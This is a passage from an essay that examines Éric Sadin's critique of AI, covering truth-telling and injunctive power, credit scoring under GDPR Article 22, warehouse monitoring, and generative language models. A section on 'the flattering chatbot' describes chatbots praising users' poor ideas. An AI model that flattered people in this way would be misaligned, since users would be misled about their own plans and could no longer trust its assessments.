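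They explain better than Sadin does why the results look objective. Traditional statistics rested on conventions. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet built his social physics around the "average man", which was both an ideal and a description. Statisticians also have to agree on categories, such as who counts as unemployed, and anyone who dislikes the figures can dispute the categories. Data mining appears to need neither an average nor a hypothesis, because the software finds the patterns itself. The data are mostly traces of things people do without meaning to communicate anything, such as buying something or making a journey, so they seem free of deception. The resulting norms then appear to come straight from reality, which leaves critics nothing to dispute.

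Rouvroy and Berns do not accept this appearance, insisting that such systems carry the expectations of the people who designed them. Rouvroy later added that data scientists have to clean "raw" data, stripping away the context that gave them meaning. Rouvroy and Berns ask readers to keep doubting whether correlations are sufficient, to distinguish correlation from cause, and to watch for predictions that help bring about their own results. Sadin also defends doubt, writing that the openness of the real requires it, but he does not say what to doubt, which makes their advice easier to follow than his.

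Rouvroy soon had second thoughts about the phrase. In October 2014 she spoke at Stiegler's seminar at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, under a title about the digital regime of truth that someone else had chosen for her. The French transcript appeared as *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015). She told the audience that she saw less a new regime of truth than a crisis of all such regimes. She argued that truth has to pass through an ordeal, such as an investigation, an examination or the testimony of a witness, whereas data mining produces hypotheses that nobody has to verify as long as they work. An online bookshop can recommend a novel without knowing anything true about the reader's taste, as long as enough readers buy it. Rouvroy concluded that the concept of truth no longer had a place here, although she conceded that this might depend on how one defines truth. Her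 examples, confession and testimony, come from the later Foucault. On his earlier definition, a procedure that a society accepts as a source of truth would still qualify.

Stiegler had doubts too, for another reason. He held that any rational person has to distinguish fact, what happens to be the case, from law, the principles by which people judge it. Stiegler thought Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, had erased this distinction in 2008 by announcing that correlations made theory obsolete. He answered with Immanuel Kant's division between the understanding, which analyses, and reason, which decides. Machines can take over the analysis, but someone still has to decide what it means. His example was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted to Congress during the 2008 financial crisis that the models he had trusted used only about twenty years of data. Faultless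 calculations could still lead bankers to disaster. Stiegler did not want to ban such systems. He thought that every regime of truth depends on techniques for recording thought, beginning with writing, and he wanted digital tools that would help people interpret.

Rouvroy's argument fits the bookshop example better than the hospital one. Developers can check a mammogram program against biopsies, so its findings do go through an ordeal. Part of her argument is also dated. She said in 2014 that "we are no longer in language", because the systems she had in mind worked on signals such as clicks and locations, but chatbots work in language, and many of their users confide in them. Sadin, by contrast, predicted in 2018 that chatbots and virtual assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and the real. Stiegler's distinction is more useful to Sadin than Rouvroy's denial,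 because it lets him admit that a system is often right and still insist that someone has to judge what follows.

### Are probabilities truths?

An engineer might reply that these systems state only probabilities, not truths. The difference can be large. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer. A program correctly flags 9 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 990 healthy women, which is about 50. Only 9 of the 59 women it flags, or roughly 15%, have cancer. The program is good by ordinary standards, but anyone who takes a flag to mean that a woman has cancer will usually be wrong.

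Sadin can accept all this, because his claim is about how people take the result. According to Sutherland, Sadin thinks the systems not only offer probabilities but also assert a truth on which people then have to act. Whether he is right depends a great deal on how the result is presented. When a weather forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, people still decide whether to take an umbrella. A navigation app that shows one route in bold and the others in grey has mostly decided for them, although its estimate is no more certain than the forecast. The engineer's reply is a good reason to show the odds, but it refutes Sadin only where users see and understand them.

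Generated text raises a different problem. *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the journal Semiotica, argues that artificial statements are neither true nor false in the way human ones are, because machines cannot anchor themselves in reality through perception. If this is right, it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as a witness. But people make that mistake easily, since a machine's sentence looks just like one from somebody who knows. Sadin's argument depends only on readers believing such sentences, and a theory about what the sentences really are will not stop them.

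### Why not trust a reliable source?

A more serious objection is that it is rational to trust a better source. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Patients cannot read their own scans, so they rely on a radiologist, and nobody accuses them of giving up their autonomy. If a program is right more often than the radiologist, the same reasoning favours the program. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Sadin's defence of independent judgment would seem to rule out ordinary expertise along with AI.

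Sadin could point out that a human expert can also be held to account. A patient can ask a radiologist for reasons, get a second opinion from another hospital and complain if something goes wrong. These are real differences, but institutions can reduce them by testing programs independently and making someone liable for their errors. He also objects that the systems mainly serve private interests. That is a good reason to distrust a shampoo recommendation from a firm that sells shampoo, but a weaker reason to distrust a cancer finding, unless the hospital or the manufacturer gains from a particular answer.

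A better reply starts from how anyone could know that a system is reliable. A biopsy can show whether a diagnostic program was right about a lump, and a driver can time two routes home. AI systems now also write mathematical proofs that separate software can check step by step. In these cases reliability means something definite, and trust can be reasonable. No comparable check exists for the claim that one applicant is the best person for a job, because the company never learns how the others would have done. The standard is also in dispute, because managers and colleagues may want different things from the new employee. A system's consistency in applying one standard is no evidence that the standard is right.

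Rouvroy and Berns worried about self-fulfilling predictions, which make the problem worse. If a bank charges a borrower a higher rate because a system predicts default, the higher payments make default more likely. The system then builds a good record partly by causing the defaults it predicts, and the next bank will trust it because of that record.

Sadin weakens his argument by treating all these cases alike. He lists the fastest road and the best applicant together as truths that people now get from computers, although a driver can check the first and an employer can hardly check the second. In a later book he compares digital systems to the ghost in *Hamlet*, which, as Arroyo recounts, reveals a hidden truth and so moves Hamlet to act. But Hamlet suspects that the ghost may be a devil, and he stages a play to see whether his uncle looks guilty. Hamlet's example supports trusting a source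 after testing it, so Sadin's argument is strongest where no test is possible or where institutions do not bother with one.

### The flattering chatbot

Aletheic power, as described so far, resembles the authority of an expert. But chatbots often agree with their users and praise their ideas, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that tells a man his poor business plan is brilliant has not revealed anything hidden from him.

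Sadin's readers disagree about whether this counts as stating the truth. Arroyo describes AI as an expert at assessing reality, more trustworthy than we are. Pizarro Contreras describes aletheic power as the capacity to state a highly persuasive "truth". His example is YouTube, whose suggestions seem to match expectations so exactly that users sink into a drowsy comfort. He thinks the effect is stronger in a scientific culture, where people assume that whatever is quantitative must be true. He pairs aletheic power with a second power that Sadin finds in AI and names after *kairos*, the Greek word for the right moment. Through this second power, the system immediately adjusts its next suggestion when a user rejects one.

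The two interpretations differ on the effect of unwelcome news. An expert gains authority by being right about it, as when a scan reveals a tumour in someone who feels well, while a flatterer loses favour by bringing it. Sadin's writing supports both interpretations, since he describes systems that know reality better than we do and also assistants that resemble "a loving mother or a guardian angel". Either way, YouTube is a poor example of stating the truth, because a suggested video implies at most that the viewer will like it, and viewers can judge that for themselves within a minute.

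The two can still work together. Praise from a chatbot would mean little to someone who thought it was built to give praise, but it means more to someone who believes it has read everything and has no reason to lie. The flattery then depends on a reputation for expertise that other uses of AI have earned. This fits Sadin's account if aletheic power means that people believe the system, but not if it depends on the system being accurate.

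It fits his idea of delegation less well. The man with the business plan had already made up his mind, and the chatbot repeated his opinion back to him with approval. He resembles the tyrant individual of Sadin's 2020 book, who trusts only his own perception. A flattering chatbot lets such a person keep trusting only himself while feeling that an impartial source agrees, so he can accept a machine's authority without the conflict one would otherwise expect. We could tell how much judgment he had handed over only if the chatbot told him that the plan was bad. Dropping the plan would show that he had been deferring to the chatbot, while rephrasing the question until it agreed with him would show that he had not.

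## From stated truth to instruction: injunctive power

A doctor can believe what a scan shows and still have to decide what to do about it. Sadin thinks AI closes this gap between finding and action. In the 2018 book, he writes that the results of automated analysis are more than supposedly accurate equations: "they have a truth value insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated" (Sutherland's translation). He calls this capacity of a finding to demand a matching action a "power of injunction", or power to order. It is distinct from aletheic power, which gets the finding accepted as true.

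In his interview with Carmona, Sadin explained the idea by distinguishing exactness from truth. An exact statement only reproduces a supposedly objective state of affairs, whereas people are expected to adjust their conduct to a truth, as he uses the word, as soon as somebody states it. Every stated truth therefore has, in his view, a hidden "performative" dimension, a word the philosopher J. L. Austin had used for utterances that do something, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

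The idea that a truth by itself tells people what to do fails as a theory of truth. It may be raining in Lima, but nobody in Paris has to do anything about it. Even a relevant truth gives people a reason to act only if they want something. The fastest road matters to a driver in a hurry but hardly to one who wants to see the coast. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

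Sadin's claim is more plausible for findings that organisations pay for so that they can act on them. A bank, for example, calculates a borrower's solvency to decide whether to lend. Its managers have decided what they want before the calculation begins, so the result looks like a complete reason for acting, and an employee who receives it may not notice that somebody chose the goal. Having to act quickly makes this worse, and Sadin writes that the systems push people to act as quickly as possible, "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination".

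Sadin traces the change to the Second World War, when J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed a computer for the American army's ballistics calculations. In his account, the machine signalled the right moment to fire. But the army commissioned the computer, ENIAC, to calculate tables for gunners to consult, and it did not start work until after the war. A better precursor is the anti-aircraft "director", a wartime device that tracked an aircraft and kept the guns aimed at where it would be a few seconds later.

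### Three degrees of instruction

In his article for Página/12, Sadin distinguishes three degrees of injunctive power. The mildest is incitement, as when a digital assistant suggests a diet. The next is prescription, and his example is the granting of a bank loan. The strongest is compulsion, which he finds above all in the workplace, where systems dictate the gestures people must carry out. He gave Carmona two more examples: a sports coaching app that suggests a food supplement (incitement) and recruitment software that picks the candidates itself (prescription).

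The scale leaves out who receives the instruction. A dieter and a warehouse worker each receive the instruction and live with the result. With a loan, the instruction goes to a bank employee, and the applicant learns only the outcome. Unlike the dieter, who can ignore the assistant, the applicant receives no instruction to ignore.

Sadin had earlier classified AI's abilities differently. In *La inteligencia artificial* (Sadin, 2019), an extract from the Spanish edition of his 2016 book, he credits AI with the ability to interpret, suggest and decide. He gives a borrower's solvency as an example of interpretation there, but by 2018 he was using the loan as an example of prescription. The calculation could be identical in both cases, since the difference lies in what the bank does with the result.

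Sadin's example of deciding is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities without anyone's approval. This does not fit any of the three degrees of injunctive power, which all involve instructing a person who could in principle do otherwise. In high-frequency trading, the program places the order itself and nobody receives an instruction. The same is true of AI agents that act for their users.

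### The right moment, and the invisible hand

Sadin pairs aletheic power with kairos power, the power of good timing. Advice is easier to follow when it comes at the right time, so a coaching app's recommendation of a supplement just after a run is more likely to be followed than a leaflet's. The software also corrects itself when a recommendation fails, and Pizarro Contreras expects the error to shrink towards zero without human supervision.

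But it shrinks only by the measure the developers chose. If they count clicks, the app will get better at producing clicks, whether or not the supplements do any good.

Sadin thinks kairos power is a new kind of power. In the 2018 book he writes that power has always rested on authority, constraint and fear, whereas this kind works by serving people's own intentions. That describes the coaching app well, but not the warehouse, where workers follow the screen because they could lose their jobs. So kairos power explains incitement, but Sadin still needs the older kinds of power to explain compulsion.

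He also writes of an "automated invisible hand". Adam Smith's invisible hand described how people pursuing their own gain can bring about a result that none of them intended. In Sadin's version, sensors and software do the coordinating. Each finding triggers an action, the system measures the effect, and the measurement leads to another finding. Pizarro Contreras adds that the software constantly compares everything it manages, such as employees, suppliers and raw materials, and weighs benefits against costs to decide where each should go.

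A navigation app, for example, can send drivers down a quiet street to avoid a jam, then send later drivers elsewhere once that street fills up. Nobody decided that the street should carry through traffic. The comparison with Smith is limited, however, because the app, unlike a market's invisible hand, belongs to a company that could take the street off its routes at any time.

### One loan application

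Suppose Claire asks a bank for €12,000 to buy a van. The figures in this example are invented. The bank's software collects data from her application and a credit agency and turns them into points.

| Item in Claire's file | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 500 |
| Net income of €2,100 a month | +70 |
| No other debts | +40 |
| Only 14 months in her present job | −30 |
| Two changes of address in three years | −25 |
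| One phone bill paid late | −45 |
| **Score** | **510** |

From past loans, the bank estimates that 8% of borrowers with Claire's score default and 92% repay. This estimate alone doesn't determine whether the bank should refuse her a loan.

The refusal comes from the threshold. The bank earns €600 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses €9,400 on an average default, so it breaks even when 6% of borrowers default (0.94 × 600 = 0.06 × 9,400 = 564). The managers set the threshold at 540, the score that corresponds to 6%. At Claire's 8%, the bank would lose €200 per loan on average. A public lender that wanted to help people start businesses might accept that loss and lend to her with the same score.

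The file now reaches a clerk, whose screen shows 510 and the word "refuse". Claire explains that she paid the phone bill late because she was in hospital. Without that penalty she would have 555 points and pass. The clerk believes her and may override the recommendation, but only in 2 of the 40 files she handles each month. Each exception requires written reasons and a manager's signature, which takes an hour, while a refusal takes ten minutes. If Claire defaults, the clerk's record will show that the clerk made an exception for her, but nobody will know if the clerk refuses someone who would have repaid.

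The clerk refuses, though no rule forces her to and she may even think the decision is wrong. She is in much the same position as Rouvroy's judge, who is safer following the software. She could have used her own judgment, since she had relevant information that the software lacked, but the quota, the extra hour and the one-sided record kept her from doing so.

The refusal then becomes data for a second bank. This bank uses the same scorecard with a lower threshold of 505, so Claire would have passed with 510. But it deducts 15 points for a recent refusal, which leaves her with 495, and it turns her down too. The first bank updates its scorecard every year using only the loans it granted, so it can never learn from Claire's case that 45 points was too harsh a penalty for one late bill. It could find out by lending to 100 people whom it would normally refuse at her score, at a cost of about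 €20,000.

Several people exercised judgment before Claire applied, including the developers who decided to count phone bills and the managers who chose the threshold. None of them knew about the hospital. The example doesn't show that Claire would have done better without the software, since a clerk free to decide might have refused her because of her accent.

### Nudges, laws and locked doors

An injunction in Sadin's sense resembles several more familiar ways of directing people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for an arrangement of options that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding anything or altering the costs much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers without having to tell them anything about fruit.

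A legal command rests on the authority of whoever issues it. A speed limit binds even drivers who think it is too low, but they can challenge a fine in court or vote for people who will raise the limit. A physical constraint works without belief or authority. A locked turnstile stops everyone without a ticket, whatever they think of the fare.

Unlike a law, an injunction offers a fact as its reason, as in "take this road because it is the fastest" or "refuse this applicant because she is a bad risk." Someone who rejects it therefore looks mistaken rather than disobedient. A clerk who has no facts of her own to set against an injunction will find it hard to dispute. But an injunction loses its hold once people doubt the fact, whereas a speed limit still binds drivers who doubt the reason for it.

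Most real cases are mixtures. The diet assistant combines a fact with a nudge, and because it keeps adjusting to the user, it comes close to what the legal scholar Karen Yeung called a "hypernudge" in 2017. The loan recommendation relies on the bank's internal rules, the warehouse screen relies on an employment contract, and an app that locks a driver out works like a turnstile. Sadin's two stronger degrees therefore get most of their force from arrangements older than AI. The finding adds a justification, which can make people less inclined to question those arrangements.

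### When is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, addresses a version of Sadin's question. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

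The case that tested this rule began when a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision.

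In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The EU judges were also concerned that, under SCHUFA's view, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

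The Court's reasoning is close to Sadin's idea that a finding can amount to an instruction, but it differs in an important way because the Court looked at what the lender does. The same score is a decision if banks nearly always follow it, and only information if they treat it as one consideration among many. On this view, a score's injunctive power depends on how its users treat it.

Claire's case would be harder than the SCHUFA case because the bank calculated the score itself and an employee signed the refusal. European data protection authorities accept human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The clerk has that authority in two files out of forty. A court could reasonably call the refusal a human decision or an automated one. A bank that wants to keep its decisions outside Article 22 has a motive to keep a clerk who rarely disagrees.

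A second judgment, in February 2025, helps people in Claire's position more directly. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Claire would then learn that she was refused the loan because of the late phone bill, and would know what to contest.

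In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take fully automated decisions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it instead. Banks would gain most, since a human can always assess a loan. The change becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, already relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 act.

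### Warehouses and drivers

Amazon's French warehouses come closer to Sadin's third degree. Workers there carry scanners that record each item they put away or pack. One indicator flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Others recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes, and of ten minutes or more. In January 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced a €32 million fine for what it called an "excessively intrusive" system. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that CNIL judged the inactivity indicators illegal and found it excessive to keep all the data on every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. Amazon disagreed with CNIL's findings.

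The scanner measures interruptions but does not forbid them. It has force because workers know a supervisor can see the figures. According to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a French government page, CNIL objected that employees might have to justify every pause. An employer who wants to discipline someone would normally have to give reasons, but here the record puts the worker on the defensive before anyone has made an accusation. It works as an instruction not to pause, even if no manager has issued one. Sadin's account of findings that call for action explains this better than his image of systems that dictate gestures.

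In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million and held that some of the real-time productivity tracking was lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. Enforcement Tracker's database entry on the penalty, *Amazon France Logistique*, lists GDPR articles on matters such as the amount of data and the information given to staff, but not Article 22.

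In his 2018 article, Sadin complained that whenever people raise the ethics of AI, they discuss personal data and private life and miss the new ways of organising existence. The Amazon case largely supports this complaint. The authorities examined how precisely a company may time its workers and how long it may keep the results, but the privacy rules did not require them to decide whether software should set the pace of work at all.

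Cases about drivers have gone further because they concern decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges found the employees' role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions, 55 times what Amazon has to pay. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

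Sadin would expect little from any of this. He told Carmona that faith in regulation is a lamentable naivety, because lawmakers in liberal democracies write laws to support the data economy. The Digital Omnibus supports his view, but the directive and the SCHUFA judgment weaken it. The Amsterdam ruling suggests a better reason for doubt than lawmakers' motives. A company can satisfy a rule that requires a human decision by hiring someone to click "confirm", unless judges examine how much that person really decides.

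### Who gives the order?

An obvious objection to the idea of injunctive power is that software does not order anyone to do anything. The bank refused Claire, and Amazon chose to time its workers. If the bank's managers lowered the threshold to 500, she would get the loan with the same score. Sutherland's complaint that Sadin attributes one logic to competing firms supports this objection. A bank wants fewer defaults and a retailer wants faster parcels, and those aims explain what each does without a "power of injunction". Sadin's own examples also support it. He notes in the 2016 extract that some insurance companies preferred the evaluations of IBM's Watson system to those of doctors when signing contracts, but it was the insurers who gave Watson that role.

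The objection is right about who is responsible. SCHUFA in effect argued that someone else gave the order, and a bank could just as easily blame SCHUFA's score. Such excuses are easier to believe when people describe technology as issuing orders.

The bank's managers gave a general order about everyone below 540, not one about Claire in particular, and the clerk who met her had little freedom to depart from it. Bureaucracies worked like this long before computers. A rulebook that barred loans to anyone with less than two years in a job would have stopped Claire too. But she could have read that rule and argued that it was unfair, and the clerk could have explained it. They have much less to discuss when the decision depends on a score built from hundreds of variables, which changes whenever the bank updates its model.

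A finding also changes how a manager can speak to staff. A manager who says "Work faster" is making a demand, and workers or their union can answer with a demand of their own. If the manager instead says "You were inactive for eleven minutes," that is a statement of fact, and a worker who replies is already explaining herself. The manager is still telling her to work faster, but does not have to defend it as an order.

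## Generative AI: systems that write and speak in people's place

Until recently, Sadin wrote mostly about systems that assess things, such as a person's credit or a mammogram. He thinks an "intellectual and creative turn" of AI began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written instructions with fluent text. He also used that phrase as the subtitle of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*. He told Perfil that he normally sleeps very well but slept badly the night of the release, because he saw at once that this was a change of a kind people rarely experience. In his view, the main task people now delegate is speaking in their own name.

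Sadin explained in an interview with Sarchman (2024) that he had planned *La Vie spectrale* as a study of how life moved onto screens during the pandemic, but had to rework the book when ChatGPT appeared partway through. He still discusses his older theme in the opening pages of the Spanish edition, *La vida espectral* (Sadin, 2024). He treats the launch of the iPhone in January 2007 as a key date in human history, and calls the constant guidance of its apps an "algorithmic Shintoism", after the Japanese religion whose name means "the way of the gods".

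Sadin opens the 2025 book with a fable, in an introduction that Caja Negra published in Spanish. Young nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, then compete to find voices of their own. One morning a few birds announce that they have invented automata that compose songs on request. Nearly all the others rush to use them, saying this will free their time for other activities, but nobody ever learns what those activities are. Sadin's moral is that even the gifted will choose comfort over the tiring use of their gifts.

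The fable suits a poem or a love letter better than most of what people ask a chatbot to write, such as a third reminder about an unpaid invoice. Besonías (2026), a Spanish teacher, makes a broader complaint in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*. He argues that every technology gives something and takes something away, as a car gets its driver there sooner but spoils the view. He also finds his teenage pupils selective, not stupid, and says that with motivation and some guidance, a pupil who was staring at a phone a few hours earlier gets down to work.

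### Dead language and linguistic capitalism

Sadin calls the text that chatbots produce *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech, meaning a language made out of what people have already said. He told Libération (2025) that the machine follows each word with the one that has most often come after it in the past, so it tends to repeat what has already happened. People, he says, work by association. Each person connects thoughts differently, and nobody knows exactly what they will say next. In the Sarchman interview, he gives the example of WhatsApp, which suggests "evening" or "afternoon" to anyone who types "I'll see you this". He expects such standardised language to surround people until it shapes their thoughts as well.

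Sadin calls the business that profits from this language "linguistic capitalism". Firms want to sell subscriptions to machines that speak in people's place. They also want to stay in close, constant contact with each user, so that a chatbot can find the words most likely to move that person and steer them, mainly towards buying things. Some users already treat chatbots as psychological coaches, and Sadin notes that a few of these relationships have ended in suicide.

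Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher in Lausanne, was applying the phrase to Google by 2011, before Sadin used it. Google auctions words to advertisers, so an insurer can bid to appear when someone searches for "car insurance", and every word has a price that changes with demand. Kaplan pointed out that Google gains when its spelling correction and autocompletion turn an odd query into a common one, because advertisers bid on common words. This is a more exact reason than Sadin gives for why a company might want language to become uniform. In Kaplan's version people still write the words and a company trades in them, whereas in Sadin's the company supplies them.

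The two commercial aims Sadin describes don't always go together. A subscription brings in the same money whatever shoes the subscriber buys, so the firm profits from keeping users, not from steering their shopping. Steering pays only if the firm also earns from advertising or commissions.

### Images that anyone can make

Sadin's concern about images is "generalised indistinction", a condition in which people no longer know where an image came from or even whether it is a photograph. He told Libération that a society needs common points of reference as well as common principles, and that without them people stop understanding one another and become more violent.

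Sarchman offered Sadin a good counterexample from March 2024, when news organisations refused to circulate a doctored photograph of Kate Middleton, the Princess of Wales. Sadin replied that within two years people would respond to any photograph by asking, "Do you believe it?" But newspaper readers could never verify a photograph just by looking at it. They relied on the agency that published it, and they still can. Indistinction is a greater danger for images that nobody vouches for, including a great many on social media.

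A "fantasy image" is one that somebody makes to match a private wish. Sadin's example is the video that showed Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu enjoying a Gaza rebuilt as a "Riviera". He argues that it could affect even viewers who didn't believe it, because it made a grotesque idea seem conceivable. Propaganda films have long done the same, but they needed a studio. Sadin also expects people to generate novels, films and music to suit their own tastes, and so to lose the interest in somebody else's singularity that he considers the point of art.

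### Anhumanity, total power and the autumn of 2026

Sadin uses "anhumanity" to mean an absence of people, not cruelty. It is the stage of history at which human beings intervene less and less in events, because some systems organise affairs while others take over people's most basic faculties. His main evidence is paid work. He told Libération that more than 70% of the world's jobs are in services, where most work draws on the intellect, and that no further sector exists to take in the people whom AI displaces. The figure is about right for industrialised countries, but services employ only around half of the world's workers. Being unable to name the next sector is also weak evidence that there won't be one, since a farm labourer in 1850 could not have named most of today's service jobs.

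"Total power" is the most sweeping of Sadin's new terms. In a passage that appears in Sébastien Navarro's review for À contretemps, *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, Sadin asks that the term be capitalized and describes an all-knowing force that will inspire people's acts, thoughts, words and relationships. He insists that it is unlike any earlier kind of power. Navarro wonders whether it is simply a mature form of what Ellul called technique. That seems right, because total power looks like aletheic and kairos power extended to language. The only real addition is that a chatbot can supply the words in which people think.

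In the autumn of 2026 Sadin repeated all this in harsher terms. "AI reeks of death", he told Verdú (2026) in *Eric Sadin*, an El País interview in which he also argued that governments should have banned it. He told Perfil that humanity had sunk very low by getting machines to speak in its name, and that people had rushed to use them without *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. He also criticised his likely readers, saying that nobody can be an anticapitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. He had already told Agüero (2026), in *Èric Sadin, filósofo*, that there would soon be two types of human being, the "new slaves" and those who refuse to submit to automation.

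Sadin told Sarchman that he had already called for a ban in December 2022, when others were asking only for a moratorium. The best-known call for a moratorium, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, came in March 2023, so he may be dating his own demand too early.

### Does this extend the aletheic claim or replace it?

Sadin still makes his older claim. He told Perfil in November 2026 that when a system tells people what to do, its word takes on the value of a truth that prescribes how to act. In the introduction to the 2025 book, he calls chatbots "robotised oracles". The new concepts extend aletheic power where advice is concerned, because systems now advise with the same authority on almost any subject, in ordinary sentences.

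A man who asks a chatbot to write a condolence letter hands over the decision about what to say to a grieving friend. He is delegating his judgment, even though the system has revealed no hidden truth to him.

The claims about images do conflict with the older theory, at least in their strong form. À contretemps quotes Sadin as writing that the categories "true" and "false" will become obsolete and give way to an atmosphere of fantasy. If that happened, nobody would want to know the truth, so no system could have the authority to state it.

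His more modest claim, that people can't tell real pictures from fake ones, fits the older theory well. Someone who doubts a picture may ask a chatbot about it. In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza. Grok wrongly placed it in Yemen several years earlier, according to the news agency AFP, whose photographer had taken it. Fake images can thus increase the demand for a machine that settles what is real. That would connect the two halves of Sadin's theory, but only if people still care about the truth.

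### How a language model produces text

Sadin's idea of a dead language depends on his description of how chatbots work, though he doesn't claim to be an engineer. IHU (2023) reported that he told an audience he did not know exactly what AI was and had been trying for years to define it.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next. Developers first divide a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model sees a passage without its next token and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, gives the example "Marie's favourite dish is", after which "pizza"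 has a higher probability than "wood". The probability of a whole text is the product of such steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on everything that came before, not only on the last word.

To write, the software runs the model on the text so far, chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose that after "I'll see you this" the model gives "evening" a probability of 50%, "afternoon" 30%, "weekend" 15% and everything else 5%. If the software always took the most probable token, the same question would always get the same answer, as Longo notes, so developers add chance. In top-k sampling, the software draws from the k most probable tokens. If k is 2, "evening" comes up 62.5% of the time and "afternoon" 37.5%. In top-p sampling, it draws from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose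 probabilities together reach a chosen total. If the total is 90%, the group also includes "weekend".

Developers then train the model further by reinforcement, having it produce complete answers and rewarding some of them. For conversation, the reward usually depends on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 1,000 times and succeeds three times. The training software makes the steps in those three attempts more probable, so a rare line of reasoning can become a common one. The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

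Sadin describes a program much simpler than a language model, one that takes a word and picks the word that most often follows it. Old phone keyboards worked roughly this way. A language model can't rely on such counts, because most long passages have never occurred before. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, while Longo puts the text behind GPT-4 (2023) at 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹³. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but even sensible sentences soon become unique as they get longer. The model therefore has to estimate what would fit a text that nobody has written yet. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities also reflect what earned a reward, so they no longer record how people usually write.

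Sadin's complaint about uniformity may still be right for another reason. If the people who compare a chatbot's answers during training prefer a tidy, agreeable style, the chatbot will use that style more often, however varied the texts it learned from were. Chatbots would then sound alike because companies trained them to please, and companies could train them differently.

Sadin also overstates how original human speech is. People use stock phrases in thank-you cards, and everyone learns to talk from others. Sadin himself admires nightingales for copying their elders and mixing old melodies like a DJ. So learning from existing material cannot be what makes a language dead.

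### Can a machine produce something new?

Longo has a better argument against machine creativity. He accepts that language models produce new sequences of words, but compares these to the shapes of hurricanes, which are also new and unpredictable without being creative. He thinks real novelty changes what things mean and comes from living beings with a body, a history and something to lose. A jazz singer who alters a few notes of a standard, for example, takes a risk in front of an audience. Astronomers who adopted the Sun's point of view could not have deduced it from their data.

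He applies this to mathematics, where he says every new proof requires new concepts. He also says language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an impossibility, because the chains of connections are too long for them.

The AI proofs of 2026 show that Sadin is wrong about what machines can produce. The clearest case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule, so that the colour at one end determines the only permitted colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by colouring one point, following the links to colour the rest, and trying another first colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where the best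 colouring obeys almost all the rules from networks where the best colouring obeys hardly any. This means that a fast method for distinguishing them would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, including a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The model could not have copied the proof, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her opinion is better evidence of novelty than the Lean check, which can establish only that the proof is correct.

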